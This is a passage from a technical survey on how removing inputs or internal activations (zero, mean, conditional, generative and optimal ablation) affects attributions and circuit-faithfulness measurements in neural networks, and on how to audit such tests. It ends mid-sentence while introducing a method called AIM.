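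For models made of decision trees, one version of SHAP uses an approximation that takes less computation. When a tree splits on a removed feature, this version follows both branches and weights each by the share of the training data that followed it.

All these estimates are hard to check because the true averages are known only for artificial data. A set of 20 features also has more than a million possible subsets to keep, and a generative model or surrogate may be accurate for some subsets and poor for others.

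A simple example shows how much the choice of replacement matters. Let f = 3x₁, and suppose x₂ always equals x₁ in the data. Both inputs average 0.5 over the data. For the input in question, both are 2, so the output is 6.

| | Zero | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output after removing x₁ | 0 | 1.5 | 6 |
| Drop from removing x₁ | 6 | 4.5 | 0 |
| Drop from removing x₂ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Drop from removing both | 6 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
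| Shapley value of x₁ | 6 | 4.5 | 2.25 |
| Shapley value of x₂ | 0 | 0 | 2.25 |

Under conditional removal, taking away x₁ alone doesn't change the output, because x₂ = 2 implies that x₁ is also 2. The output drops only when both are missing, so the Shapley values split the 4.5 drop equally between the two features, even though the model ignores x₂.

### Should removal break the link between features?

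Researchers disagree about whether giving credit to x₂ is a mistake. *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models* (Jumelet and Zuidema, 2023) summarises the argument that it is. In Janzing and colleagues' view, removing a feature is an intervention, like changing one number in the model's input and leaving the rest alone. This should break the dependence between the removed feature and the others, so choosing replacement values to fit the others is wrong in principle.

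Chen and colleagues describe a case that supports this view. A model that predicted mortality did not use BMI, but conditional Shapley values still gave BMI high importance because it was correlated with features the model did use, such as arm circumference and blood pressure. This would mislead a developer looking for a bug in how the model handles BMI.

Frye and colleagues defend the opposite view, that inputs should stay on the data manifold, the set of combinations that occur in practice. An example with two models shows why. On data where x₁ always equals x₂, the models

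f = 3x₁ and g = 3x₁ + 10(x₁ − x₂)

give the same output for every real input. Marginal removal of x₁ lowers the output of f by 4.5 but lowers the output of g by 19.5, because the second term is no longer zero once x₁ and x₂ differ. The extra 15 comes entirely from inputs that never occur. Conditional removal gives 0 for both models.

Marginal removal suits questions about the model's formula, such as whether changing one field on a loan application would change the decision. In the example, it correctly shows that changing x₁ alone affects g more than f. Conditional removal suits questions about information, such as how much a person's gender reveals about the model's output. If a lender left gender out of the model, its marginal value would be exactly zero, but its conditional value can still show a dependence through occupation or income.

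Chen and colleagues take much the same position and recommend each method for different purposes. They also point out that both methods satisfy the axioms of Shapley values once the tester has chosen how to remove features, so the axioms give no reason to prefer one over the other.

Neither method predicts what would happen if a person changed a feature in real life. Losing weight would lower a patient's BMI and might also lower their blood pressure, while marginal removal changes only the BMI value in the model's input. Predicting the real effect requires a causal graph (a diagram of which features cause which others), which is rarely available.

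A method's name doesn't always show how it removes inputs. SHAP's original definition used the conditional average, but its inventors suggested the marginal average because it is easier to compute. Covert and colleagues note that the marginal average is the default in the software.

In a deletion test on photographs, marginal removal replaces pixels with unrelated ones and creates pictures that don't look real. Conditional removal avoids this, but a single missing pixel is usually easy to predict from its neighbours, so the drop in the model's output is close to zero almost everywhere. The test is informative only when the tester removes areas too large to predict from their surroundings.

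### Filling the gap with an image generator

Chang and colleagues use a generative model to fill in missing parts of an image. Their method, FIDO-CA, computes

F(x_S) = f(x_S, x̃), with x̃ drawn from p_G(X_removed | x_S),

where p_G is the distribution of fillings that the generator has learned for the visible part. One random filling replaces the average over all plausible ones, which saves time but adds chance variation. FIDO-CA then searches for the smallest region that is enough to preserve the prediction, or the smallest whose removal destroys it. Shih and colleagues criticise it as expensive because every heatmap needs its own search.

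The filling can also put back what the tester removed, as in the husky example. Balasubramanian and Feizi note that if the tester masks a dog's snout, the generator may draw another one.

Shih and colleagues object that when a ready-made generator fills in the removed inputs, the resulting heatmaps may reflect the generator more than the classifier. That is a real risk if the fillings are poor. But because the generator doesn't depend on the classifier, researchers can use one good generator to test many classifiers trained on the same data.

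Their own method, GANMEX, uses a generator to explain why an image belongs to one class and not another. It looks for the nearest realistic image of the other class:

baseline = the x̃ that minimises ‖x − x̃‖ − ln R(x̃) − ln S_t(x̃),

where R is the probability that the image is realistic and S_t is the classifier's probability for the target class t. The terms keep the baseline close to the original, realistic and in the target class, respectively. To explain why a handwritten digit is a 0 and not a 6, GANMEX keeps the C-shaped stroke that both digits share, erases the top right and closes the lower loop. Integrated Gradients then gives credit only where the two images differ.

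GANMEX builds on StarGAN, a generative adversarial network (GAN) that translates images from one class to another. In a GAN, a generator learns to make images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. StarGAN normally trains its own class detector as well. Shih and colleagues replaced that detector with the classifier they wanted to explain, kept it fixed, and added a penalty for differences from the original image. Without that penalty, a red digit could turn into a green one, even though colour was unrelated to its class.

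They tested GANMEX on photographs made by pasting objects onto background scenes, with each combination of object and scene as its own class. If two classes share a scene, only the object can distinguish them, and the attributions should lie on the object. The score is the average attribution in the shared area divided by the average in the area that differs, so lower is better:

| Baseline for Integrated Gradients | Only the object differs | Only the scene differs |
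|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.711 | 2.440 |
| Nearest training image of the target class | 0.850 | 1.254 |
| Random training images of the target class | 0.610 | 1.074 |
| GANMEX | 0.459 | 1.027 |

Over all pairs, GANMEX scored 0.747 and zero scored 1.591. The comparison is partly unfair to zero because zero contains no information about the target class. When only the scene differed, random images of the target class scored close to GANMEX. Both scores were above 1, so the average attribution was still slightly higher on the object, where it didn't belong.

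Shih and colleagues also replaced the classifier's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, which should change any heatmap that depends on what the classifier has learned. With a zero baseline, the heatmaps still showed the shape of the digit, while with GANMEX they broke up. However, GANMEX baselines depend on the classifier, so they changed too, and the result doesn't show how much the attributions would have changed with a fixed baseline.

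GANMEX gives the wrong answer when the question isn't a comparison with one class. In a classifier for apples, oranges and bananas, roundness is good evidence for an apple, but GANMEX gives it no credit when the comparison is with an orange, because both are round. The method also needs a GAN trained for each classifier, and Shih and colleagues report that its quality depends on the number of classes, the number of images in each and the size of the images.

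### Changing the network instead of the picture

Vision transformers can leave patches out by dropping their tokens. Layer masking, the method that Balasubramanian and Feizi developed for convolutional networks, achieves something similar by passing a mask through the network along with the image. The mask is 1 where the image is visible and 0 where it isn't. At each convolutional layer:

1. The program erases the hidden cells, then fills those next to the visible area with the average of their visible neighbours. It repeats this, moving inwards, until the border is at least as wide as the layer's filter.
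2. The layer applies its filters to the result as usual.
3. The program updates the mask. An output cell counts as visible if at least one of the cells under its filter was visible.

The padding in step 1 prevents false edges. If a hidden cell has visible neighbours of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, it becomes 0.7. A zero there would create a sharp boundary that edge-detecting filters would respond to.

Near the end of the network, a pooling layer averages each feature map over the whole image. Layer masking averages over only the visible cells, because otherwise hiding half the image would roughly halve the average. For example, if a map has 49 cells and the 25 visible ones add up to 20, dividing by 49 gives 0.41, while dividing by 25 gives 0.80.

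Balasubramanian and Feizi tested ResNet-50 on ImageNet by removing patches of 16 × 16 pixels in three orders. The table gives the area under the accuracy curve:

| Method | Random order | Most salient first | Least salient first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.181 | 0.340 | 0.582 |
| Grey | 0.240 | 0.374 | 0.621 |
| Layer masking | 0.577 | 0.484 | 0.703 |

Accuracy should fall fastest when the most salient patches are removed first. When black or grey replaced the removed patches, accuracy instead fell fastest with random removal, because the scattered squares disrupted the network's predictions. With layer masking, removing the most salient patches first lowered accuracy fastest, as expected. This is better evidence that layer masking works than its higher accuracy alone, because a method could also keep accuracy high by failing to remove anything.

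The mask's outline can also reveal the class, as when a black patch in the shape of sunglasses covers a pair of sunglasses. To measure this, Balasubramanian and Feizi covered objects with masks of their exact shape, then cut each mask into four pieces and moved them to opposite corners. Layer masking gave the lowest accuracy when the masks hid the objects and the highest when the pieces were moved, so the network relied less on the outline than it did with black or grey masks. The colour of black masks also misled the network, which, for instance, classified a prairie grouse as a black grouse.

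Layer masking improved LIME's explanations too. Balasubramanian and Feizi computed them for 512 images with each method, then covered the 20 top-ranked patches with grey. Accuracy (lower is better) was 70.1% for explanations made with black, 60.9% with grey and 33.4% with layer masking. Layer masking did much better than grey even though covering the patches with grey should have favoured the explanations made with grey.

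The method needs access to every layer, so testers can't use it on a model available only through an online service. It also does little when the hidden area is very small. If the tester hides a single pixel, step 1 replaces it with the average of its eight neighbours. In a network whose first filters cover more than one pixel, step 3 then marks every cell as visible. The result is much like noisy linear imputation without the noise.

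Layer masking is not always better than a plain colour. Some training recipes cover parts of the images with grey, and a ResNet-50 trained this way was about as accurate with grey or black as with layer masking, or more accurate. For classes such as crates and pizzas, grey worked best when the mask left part of the object visible.

### Replacing words

In text, the tester can replace a word, delete it or overwrite its embedding. The main options fail in different ways:

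| Method | What the model receives | Where it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Zero embedding | a position with all zeros where the word's embedding was | no real word has this embedding |
| Padding token | the filler used to bring short texts to a common length | models usually learn to skip padding, not to read it |
| Deletion | a shorter text with the gap closed | deleting "not" from "not good" leaves a positive phrase |
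| MASK token | a marker for a hidden word | the marker means nothing to a model that never trained with it |
| Sampled word | a plausible word chosen by a language model | the sampled word may be the original or a synonym |

BERT can choose the sampled words because it learned to predict hidden words from their context. Using BERT this way is conditional removal, and it has the same advantage and weakness as using an image generator.

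*Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues, 2025) compared four baselines for Integrated Gradients: zero embeddings, MASK tokens, padding tokens and the average of all the model's word embeddings. The study used BERTAgent, a version of RoBERTa that scores how strongly a text expresses the pursuit of goals. The 4,735 texts included tweets, sentences from film reviews and sentences from stories about verbal abuse.

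The choice of baseline made little difference to how much the score changed when they removed the highest-ranked words or kept only those words. Zero, padding and the average were about equal, and MASK was consistently slightly worse, by a statistically significant margin. They chose zero partly because the model's output for an all-zero text was usually closest to a neutral score.

MASK did best on another measure, approximation error, which compares the sum of the attributions with the total they should add up to. But this measures only how accurate the calculation was, so a baseline can have a very small error and still be a poor reference.

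The result seems to contradict Hase and colleagues, who found that BERT and RoBERTa kept more of their accuracy when MASK tokens replaced the removed words than when zero embeddings did. But Hase and colleagues put the replacements into the texts they tested, while Aghababaei and colleagues used them only as the starting point for computing attributions. A MASK token can therefore be a good replacement for a few missing words even if a text made entirely of MASK tokens is a poor baseline.

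How well MASK works should also depend on how the model was trained. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe Steerling-8B, a language model trained to fill in hidden words. During training, MASK replaces each token with probability t, which varies between 0 and 1, so the model sees texts with anywhere from none to all of their tokens hidden. They argue that this gives the model a learned representation of "no information at this position", which makes masked inputs familiar by design.

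The argument doesn't extend to a model trained only to predict the next word from complete text. For such a model, MASK is an unfamiliar symbol, much like a black square in a photograph. BERT is an intermediate case because its original training selected only about 15% of the tokens for prediction, so it included few texts that were mostly hidden. A classifier built on BERT may also have been trained for its task without any MASK tokens.

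Even in Steerling-8B, replacing a word with MASK removes only the information at that word's position, so the prediction may barely change if the same evidence appears elsewhere in the text.

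## Does zero mislead when internal activations are removed?

Researchers run the same kind of test inside networks. They give the model a complete input, set one component's output to zero, and use the fall in performance to measure that component's importance. The component may be a single neuron, a whole layer, or an attention head, which moves information from one token to another in a transformer. The numbers a component outputs for a given input are called its activations, and setting them to zero is called zero ablation.

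Setting an internal activation to zero leaves the input intact, so it adds no artifacts such as black squares in an image. But later layers still receive the zero, which may be an unusual value for that activation. Nothing in ordinary training makes an attention head's output average zero, unlike table columns, which often average zero because someone centred them.

### A constant part and a varying part

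Any activation can be split into its average over a set of inputs and whatever changes from one input to the next:

a(x) = μ + δ(x),

where μ is the average and δ(x) averages zero. Zero ablation removes both parts. Mean ablation replaces the activation with μ, so it removes only δ(x), the part that carries information about the input.

A made-up model with two heads shows how far apart the two results can be. It sorts inputs into two equally common classes by the sign of

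z = a + b − 10.

Head A outputs 9.9 or 10.1, independently of the class. Head B outputs 2 for one class and −2 for the other. The full model is always right.

| Head replaced | What it reveals about the class | Accuracy with zero | Accuracy with the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | nothing | 50% | 100% |
| B | everything | 50% | 50% |

Zeroing head A leaves z at −8 or −12, so the model puts every input in the same class. The head matters only because its output of about 10 cancels the −10 in the formula. As with a constant added to an input, subtracting 10 from the head's output and deleting the −10 would leave every prediction unchanged, but zeroing the head would no longer cause the drop.

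The 50% is a correct measurement, since the model does fail without that constant. It misleads only if the tester concludes that head A tells the classes apart.

### Resample and optimal ablation

Resample ablation replaces the activation with the one the same component produced for another, randomly chosen input. Every replacement is a value that really occurs, but it can favor the wrong answer. With head B, mean ablation puts z near zero, so the model gives each class a probability of about 0.5. The average loss, −ln of the probability of the right class, is then 0.69. Resample ablation gives half the inputs a value from the other class. Accuracy is again 50%, but the model gives the wrong class a high probability on those inputs, so the average loss rises to about 1.13.

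Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call these two effects deletion and spoofing. Deletion is the loss of the information the activation carried about the input. Spoofing is the harm done by the replacement value, either because it makes the model treat the input as a different one or because it is inconsistent with the rest of the network's activations. Nearly all of the effect of zeroing head A is spoofing.

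To reduce spoofing, they look for the constant that does the least damage:

a* = the a that minimises the average of L(M(x, a), M(x)),

where M(x) is the full model's output, M(x, a) is its output with the component fixed at a, and L measures how far apart the two are. They use the KL divergence for L. No formula gives a*, so they start from the mean and improve it step by step with gradient descent.

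Optimal ablation uses the constant that minimizes average loss, so no replacement chosen without looking at the input can do less damage on average. This holds even for replacements drawn at random, because their average loss is an average of the losses from individual constants, and the best constant can't do worse than that average. Any such replacement deletes the same information as optimal ablation, namely everything the component carried about the input, so any additional damage comes from spoofing. If the rest of the model is linear in the activation and L is squared error, the best constant is the mean.

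### How much damage does zero add?

Li and Janson compared the methods on GPT-2 small, an early language model, using prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to". The correct next word is "John". Researchers call this task indirect object identification. Li and Janson replaced the model's 144 attention heads and 12 MLP blocks (which process each token separately) one at a time.

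Their benchmark was counterfactual ablation, which replaces an activation with its value on the same sentence with different names. This changes little besides the information the task needs, but it works only for tasks where someone can write such sentence pairs.

| Replacement | Average increase in loss | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 0.590 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 0.828 |
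| Mean | 0.0405 | 0.825 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 0.907 |

For the median component, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 17.7% as much as resampling and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. Optimal ablation does the least damage by definition, but the definition doesn't require a gap this large. On this task, most of the damage under zero ablation came from using zero as the replacement value.

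Zero and resample ablation did about the same damage on average, but zero ablation's results on which components matter matched those of counterfactual ablation, the standard here, much less closely. One would expect this if some components have large constant parts and others don't. Counterfactual ablation is an imperfect standard, however, because it leaves some information about the prompt in place, and its average increase of 0.0296 is more than eight times that of optimal ablation.

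The experiment also left out some of the cases where zero does worst. GPT-2's input began with the same start token for every prompt, and later tokens can't affect that token's activations, so they were the same every time. Li and Janson did not zero these activations in the zero ablation, because heads may read from the start token when no other token gives a strong signal. A head that mostly does this outputs nearly the same thing every time, like head A. Zeroing the start token as well would probably have widened the gap.

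They also give a reason not to require that the altered activations resemble ones the network normally produces. Any neuron's value almost follows from the values of the others in its layer, so nearly every replacement creates a combination the network has never produced. The conditional removal described for inputs helps little here, because a value that fits all the other neurons is close to the one the tester removed.

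The logit lens, a popular way to see what a language model would predict partway through its layers, is also a form of zero ablation. It applies the final output step to an intermediate activation, which Li and Janson point out is the same as zeroing every later layer. A strange early prediction may therefore mean that the model hasn't computed the answer yet, or only that the later layers' constant contributions are missing.

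### Circuits depend on the replacement

Many studies ablate hundreds of components at once to test a proposed circuit, a small subset of a model's components and connections that is supposed to perform one task. Researchers ablate everything outside the circuit and check whether the model still behaves as before. They call this faithfulness, but here the term describes a circuit rather than a heatmap.

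In the names task, the usual measure is the share of the model's preference for the right name that survives:

recovered = 100 × (circuit's score for the right name − its score for the wrong name) / (the same difference in the full model).

If the full model scores "John" 4 points above "Mary" and the circuit alone scores it 3 points above, the circuit recovers 75%.

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, retested the best-known circuit for this task. Wang and colleagues, who found the circuit, had reported a faithfulness score of 87% using mean ablation. Resampling gave lower scores than mean ablation. Ablating single connections instead of whole components raised the scores, in one version to well over 100%. Some other combinations of settings gave scores below zero. The scores also rose steadily with the number of prompts used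 to compute the mean. With different settings, Wang and colleagues might have trusted their circuit much less or included different connections in it.

A test on a larger model, Pythia-2.8B, shows that resampling can add information. The model had to name which of three sports a famous athlete played. When Miller and colleagues mean-ablated the whole model, it was right about a third of the time, which is chance. When they resampled, it was right 0% of the time, because the replacement activations always came from an athlete in a different sport. The supposed circuit also scored 0%.

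They compared only the mean and resampling on these trained models. Their evidence about zero comes from a tiny transformer that a compiler had built from a program, so its algorithm was known. At each position in a string of letters, the model outputs the share of letters so far that are "x". One connection carries only the position of each letter. Positions are the same in every string, so resampling leaves this information intact and the connection seems unnecessary. Zeroing the connection destroys the information and breaks the model.

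Both circuits are correct, but an earlier study mixed them up. It ran three circuit-finding algorithms with resample ablation but graded them against the circuit that zero ablation requires, so all three unfairly appeared to miss part of the answer. Miller and colleagues adapted two of the algorithms to work on connections and graded all three against the resampling circuit. All three found it perfectly.

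Li and Janson found similar differences when they searched for circuits automatically, though they did not include zero ablation in that comparison. With 1,000 of GPT-2's 32,491 connections kept for the names task, optimal ablation allowed circuits with 62% less loss than mean ablation did, and 88% less than resampling. The hand-built circuit also looked better under optimal ablation, where the best circuit of the same size had only 29% less loss. Under the other methods, smaller circuits had 84–85% less loss than the hand-built one. Li and Janson take this as a sign that spoofing had made a good circuit look bad. That assumes the hand-built circuit was good, which the retests by Miller and colleagues leave in some doubt.

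### When the constant part belongs to the question

Mean and optimal ablation leave the constant part in place, which is a mistake if the tester wants to study that part. Every prompt in the names task calls for a name, so whatever makes the model produce a name rather than a verb is the same each time. Mean ablation over these prompts preserves that mechanism and can't detect it. Miller and colleagues recommend zero ablation for including it in the circuit. Taking the mean over general text, where names are no more likely than usual, would also remove the mechanism.

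Zero is also the right value for someone who plans to delete a component, for example to make the model smaller. In a transformer, each head and block adds its output to a running total, so deleting a head has the same effect as setting its output to zero. Even then, the engineer may be able to keep the constant. Li and Janson mention pruning methods that leave a trained constant where a block used to be. In the made-up model, deleting head A and changing nothing else gives an accuracy of 50%, as zero ablation predicts. Deleting it and changing the −10 to 0 gives 100%, as mean ablation predicts.

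Training can also give zero a meaning. Li and Janson argue that if a network was trained with dropout, its later layers have learned that a zero carries no information about the input, so zero ablation measures deletion accurately. Dropout also rescales the surviving units, which weakens this argument, as it does for inputs. Zero ablation matches training more closely when the network was trained with layer dropout, which skips whole layers at random. Skipping a layer adds nothing to the running total, just as zeroing its output does, provided that training doesn't rescale the rest.

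The drawback is that training a network to cope with missing parts favours spreading the same work across several of them, so zeroing any one has little effect. Li and Janson argue that this makes the measurements more accurate but less useful for locating a behaviour. They did not test this experimentally.

### Features that are usually off

Zero ablation is easiest to justify when an activation is exactly zero most of the time. Suppose a neuron outputs 0 for 90% of inputs and 10 for the rest, and the next layer checks only whether the value is above 0.5. The neuron's average output is 1, so mean ablation makes the check pass for every input, which is the wrong result for 90% of them. With zero ablation, the result is wrong for only 10%, and no other constant does better.

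Sparse autoencoders produce features of this kind. A sparse autoencoder is a second model that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features out of many thousands:

activation = Σ zⱼdⱼ + remainder,

where dⱼ is the direction that stands for feature j and zⱼ is its strength, which is zero at most tokens. Researchers hope that each feature corresponds to something recognisable, such as a language or a topic.

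Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, write out what each ablation does to the activation at a given token:

zero ablation adds −zⱼdⱼ,

mean ablation adds (rⱼ − zⱼ)dⱼ,

where rⱼ is the reference average. At a token where the feature is silent, zⱼ = 0. Zero ablation then changes nothing, but mean ablation adds rⱼdⱼ and so switches the feature slightly on.

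The small amounts that mean ablation adds at tokens where a feature is inactive can cancel the effect the tester is looking for. Suppose a feature fires once in a 20-token prompt, with a strength of 40, and its average strength is 2. Zero ablation subtracts 40 at that one token. Mean ablation subtracts 38 there and adds 2 at each of the other 19 tokens, for a total of 38. If the output responds equally to the feature at every token, and in proportion to its strength, these changes cancel and mean ablation leaves the output unchanged.

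This matters most at the last token, where a language model produces its answer. Guo and colleagues selected features whose activity was associated with the answers in 11 tasks. On GPT-2 and two Gemma models, about a third of the selected features had a noticeable estimated effect when zeroed, although their activity at the last token predicted almost no effect. Nearly all of these features were inactive at the last token, so they must have acted through earlier tokens. Mean ablation would turn them on at the last token, unless the tester computed a separate average for each position from prompts in which the feature was also inactive at the last token.

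A feature's strength is a poor guide to its importance. When Gemma-2-9B completed a sentence about the language people speak in Turkey, zeroing one feature raised the probability of "Turkish" from 0.349 to 0.403. Zeroing another feature changed the activation four times as much but barely affected the probability. Guo and colleagues picked this example after seeing their main results, so it doesn't show how common such cases are.

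Zeroing a feature that is active in nearly every prompt for a task also removes its constant part, as it does for any other component. The remainder, the part of the activations that the features don't capture, is a bigger problem. Testers usually leave it unchanged, so zeroing a feature doesn't remove any information the remainder contains about the same thing. The remainder can be large: in the autoencoders that Li and Subramani (2026) used for *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, it held between 6% and 53% of the variation in the activations, depending on the layer.

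### One set of results under both zero and the mean

That study by Li and Subramani is mainly about circuits, but it offers a direct check on zero ablation because they repeated their main experiments with the mean instead of zero. They extracted circuits for six tasks, including addition, the names task and science questions, from five language models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. They used two attribution methods, EAP-IG and RelP, to choose the units of each circuit, which were either whole heads and MLP blocks or single neurons.

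Removing any large set of components does some harm, so they also ablated a random set from outside the circuit, with the same number of components of each type. Their measure of a circuit's importance is

necessity = (accuracy without the random set − accuracy without the circuit) / accuracy of the full model.

If a model scores 90% intact, 70% without the random set and 25% without the circuit, the necessity is 0.5. They also measured specificity, which is how many more points of accuracy the model loses on a task when they ablate that task's circuit than when they ablate other tasks' circuits.

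| Units and attribution method | Necessity, zero | Necessity, mean | Specificity gap, zero | Specificity gap, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and blocks, EAP-IG | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Heads and blocks, RelP | 0.11 | 0.14 | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 0.49 | 0.49 | 29.4 | 36.1 |
| Neurons, RelP | 0.50 | 0.45 | 26.8 | 30.7 |

The conclusions are the same whether removed activations are set to zero or to the mean. Ablating one task's circuit of heads and blocks reduces accuracy on the other tasks about as much as on its own. Circuits of neurons are far more specific to their task. Over all pairs of tasks, the accuracy drops under zero and mean ablation had a correlation of 0.97 for heads and blocks, and of 0.86 and 0.80 for neurons.

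The choice between zero and the mean affected individual results more than the overall averages. For the neuron circuits that EAP-IG found in Llama-3.2-3B, the specificity gap was 19.9 points when removed activations were set to zero and 32.2 points when they were set to the mean.

The choice of components may explain why Li and Subramani found this agreement while Li and Janson found large differences in GPT-2. Li and Janson measured every component separately, including any with large constant outputs. Li and Subramani zeroed components that they had already selected with two attribution methods, both of which multiply a gradient-like signal by the difference between a component's activations on two versions of a prompt. A component like head A, whose output hardly changes, gets a score near zero and is unlikely to enter a circuit. It can still end up in the random set, where zeroing it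 would lower the accuracy of the control and make the circuit look less necessary. The slightly lower necessity of heads and blocks under zero fits this explanation, although the differences are small and may have other causes.

The random control also has a weakness that switching to the mean doesn't fix. In Gemma 2 2B, the EAP-IG circuit for addition contains about 24 of the model's 26 MLP blocks, so the roughly two blocks outside it are too few to form a random set of the same size and type. The specificity gap doesn't depend on this control, so it is the more reliable of the two measures for that model.

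## How can a zero-masking result be checked?

A tester can run six checks on a zero-masking result. They are listed here from the least work to the most.

| Check | What it can reveal | What it can't reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on an all-zero input | zero counts as evidence for one class | how the model reacts to a mixture of zeros and real values |
| Remove features in random order | whether the ranking beats chance | whether lost information or the mask caused the drop |
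| Remove the lowest-ranked features first | whether the bottom of the ranking is really unimportant | whether the fill favours this kind of ranking |
| Repeat the test with two other fills | whether the result depends on zero | which fill is right |
| Split the results by class | a class in which the test doesn't work | whether the fill or the attributions are to blame |
| Use synthetic data with known features | whether high attributions land on the features that define the class | whether the same is true of real data |

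### An audit with invented numbers

Suppose a classifier sorts photographs into ten equally common classes with 90% accuracy. The tester gives it an all-zero image, and it assigns "truck" a probability of 0.72, so zero is evidence for trucks in this model. Measuring accuracy would not reveal this. Setting every pixel to zero makes all the photographs identical, so the model gives them all the same label and gets exactly 10% right, whichever label that is.

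The tester then zeroes 30% of the patches in each photograph, choosing them in three ways:

| Patches set to zero | Accuracy | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | – |
| The top-ranked 30% | 40% | 50 points |
| A random 30% | 45% | 45 points |
| The lowest-ranked 30% | 44% | 46 points |

Zeroing random patches lowers the score by 45 points, so choosing patches by attribution accounts for only 5 points of the 50-point drop. The last row is stronger evidence against the ranking, because the lowest-ranked patches should matter least, yet removing them causes a slightly larger drop than removing random ones.

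Even the 5-point difference may be partly due to chance. With 1,000 test photographs, the margin of error on the difference between two accuracies near 40–45% is about 4 points if each accuracy comes from a separate sample. Comparing both masks on the same photographs usually narrows the margin.

A ranking that looks no better than random under zero-masking isn't necessarily bad. The zeros may disrupt the model so much that even a perfect ranking would do no better. Signed attributions can also put strong evidence against the class at the bottom of the ranking, as they did in ROAR. Repeating the test with inputs ranked by absolute value will show whether the signs are the problem.

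Researchers have long compared these three orders. *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Neural Networks with Local Renormalization Layers* (2016) reports that the score fell fastest when the pixels rated most relevant were removed first, a pattern the audit lacks. An insertion test with the same fill would only repeat least-relevant-first deletion, so *READ* (2026), a paper on explaining video classifiers, reports only one of the two.

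### How much better than random?

A single random mask may be unusually harmful or harmless, so the tester needs many. In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty compare each explanation of a language model's prediction with 50 random ones. They keep the 20% of tokens with the highest attributions, remove the rest and calculate how much of the prediction survives:

retention = (s(kept words) − s(empty text)) / (s(full text) − s(empty text)),

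where s is the model's score for its original answer. Their example is the review "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie". The score is 0.78 for the full text, 0.50 for an empty one and 0.72 when only "gorgeous" and "seductive" remain, so the retention is 0.22/0.28 = 0.79. If those two words beat 46 of 50 random selections of the same size, the win rate is 92%. A useless explanation would win about half the time.

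The p-value, which is the chance of doing this well by luck, is

p = (1 + number of random selections that do at least as well) / (50 + 1).

With four such selections, p = 5/51 ≈ 0.10, so a win rate of 92% on one text is fairly weak evidence. Basu and Chakraborty use 500 texts per dataset.

They also found real cases that resemble the audit. In an experiment that removed steps from a model's written reasoning, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model had a raw score of 0.95 on common-sense questions but a win rate of only 0.19. The raw score suggests that the selected steps were essential, but the win rate means that removing random steps usually did more damage. Across 120 combinations of model, task and measure, the raw score and the random comparison led to different verdicts in 53, and the raw score was more favourable in 49 of those.

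In the main experiments, some of the 18 deletion tests mentioned earlier, in which explanations did worse than random, had win rates just under 50% (49.4% and 49.6%). "No better than random" describes those results more accurately.

The gap also varies between inputs. *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (2026) measures the gap between the attribution-ordered curve and the random one separately for each of 30 sales series, then tests whether the average gap differs from zero. For deletion, the average gap was 0.217 (p ≈ 0.00003), and it stayed significant with all five random seeds.

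For images, masks borrowed from other images, which Brocki and Chung used, are a fairer random control than scattered pixels.

A random ranking provides a baseline that uses no knowledge of which inputs matter. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) recommends also using a brute-force search to find the removal order that lowers accuracy the most. If such a search brought the accuracy in the audit down to 5%, the attribution method would have achieved 5 of the 40 percentage points by which accuracy could fall below the random baseline. But the search may favor orders in which the zeros themselves lower accuracy, as well as the loss of content, so the ranking that scores best on this test may not be the most faithful one.

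### Trying other fills

The audit can't yet distinguish a poor ranking from a destructive fill. Suppose the tester repeats it with a fill based on neighbouring pixels. Two possible outcomes, also invented, lead to opposite conclusions:

| Fill | Top-ranked 30% | Random 30% | Lowest-ranked 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 40% | 45% | 44% |
| Neighbours, outcome A | 62% | 80% | 86% |
| Neighbours, outcome B | 78% | 80% | 79% |

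In outcome A, the ranking was informative, but filling with zeros hid this. In outcome B, the ranking does little better than chance with either fill. The ranking could still be informative in outcome B, because a fill made from neighbours can restore the content that the tester removed. Trying a third fill with a different weakness helps to check for this. For vision transformers, *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI, recommends blocking attention to the removed patches, which needs no fill.

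When the aim is to compare several attribution methods, the tester ranks them under each fill and computes Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of methods and d is the difference between a method's two ranks. If zero ranks five methods 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and the mean ranks them 2, 1, 3, 5, 4, then Σd² = 4 and ρ = 0.8. That sounds high, but two unrelated rankings of five methods reach 0.8 or more about 7% of the time. The scores should appear next to the ranks, since a reversal like those Picard and colleagues found may involve methods that are nearly tied.

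In language models, a different way of removing words can reverse the verdict on a single explanation. Basu and Chakraborty compared deletion with retrieval infill, which replaces words with words from other texts and avoids those that reveal the answer. They count a win rate above 55% as positive evidence. Changing the method moved the result across that line in 5 of 28 comparisons of attention-based explanations. These are the win rates for three of the 28:

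| Model and task | Deletion | Retrieval infill |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, whether one sentence follows from another | 86.4% | 42.6% |
| Llama 3.2, long film reviews | 71.3% | 91.8% |
| Qwen 2.5, whether one sentence follows from another | 77.3% | 77.5% |

Neither method is always stricter. Basu and Chakraborty suggest that deletion does worse on long reviews because it leaves so little text. They recommend reporting at least two removal methods with random controls, and treating any disagreement as real uncertainty about the explanation. Agreement between methods, as with Qwen, is stronger evidence, but two methods can share the same flaw. Words taken from other texts may also add their own evidence.

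### AIM: copying values from an adversarial input

Hsieh and colleagues designed AIM, published in May 2026, to avoid both the holes that zeros leave and the content that interpolation restores. AIM starts by making an adversarial copy of the input, a version with small changes that cause the model to make mistakes. It adds a little random noise, then repeats this step ten times:

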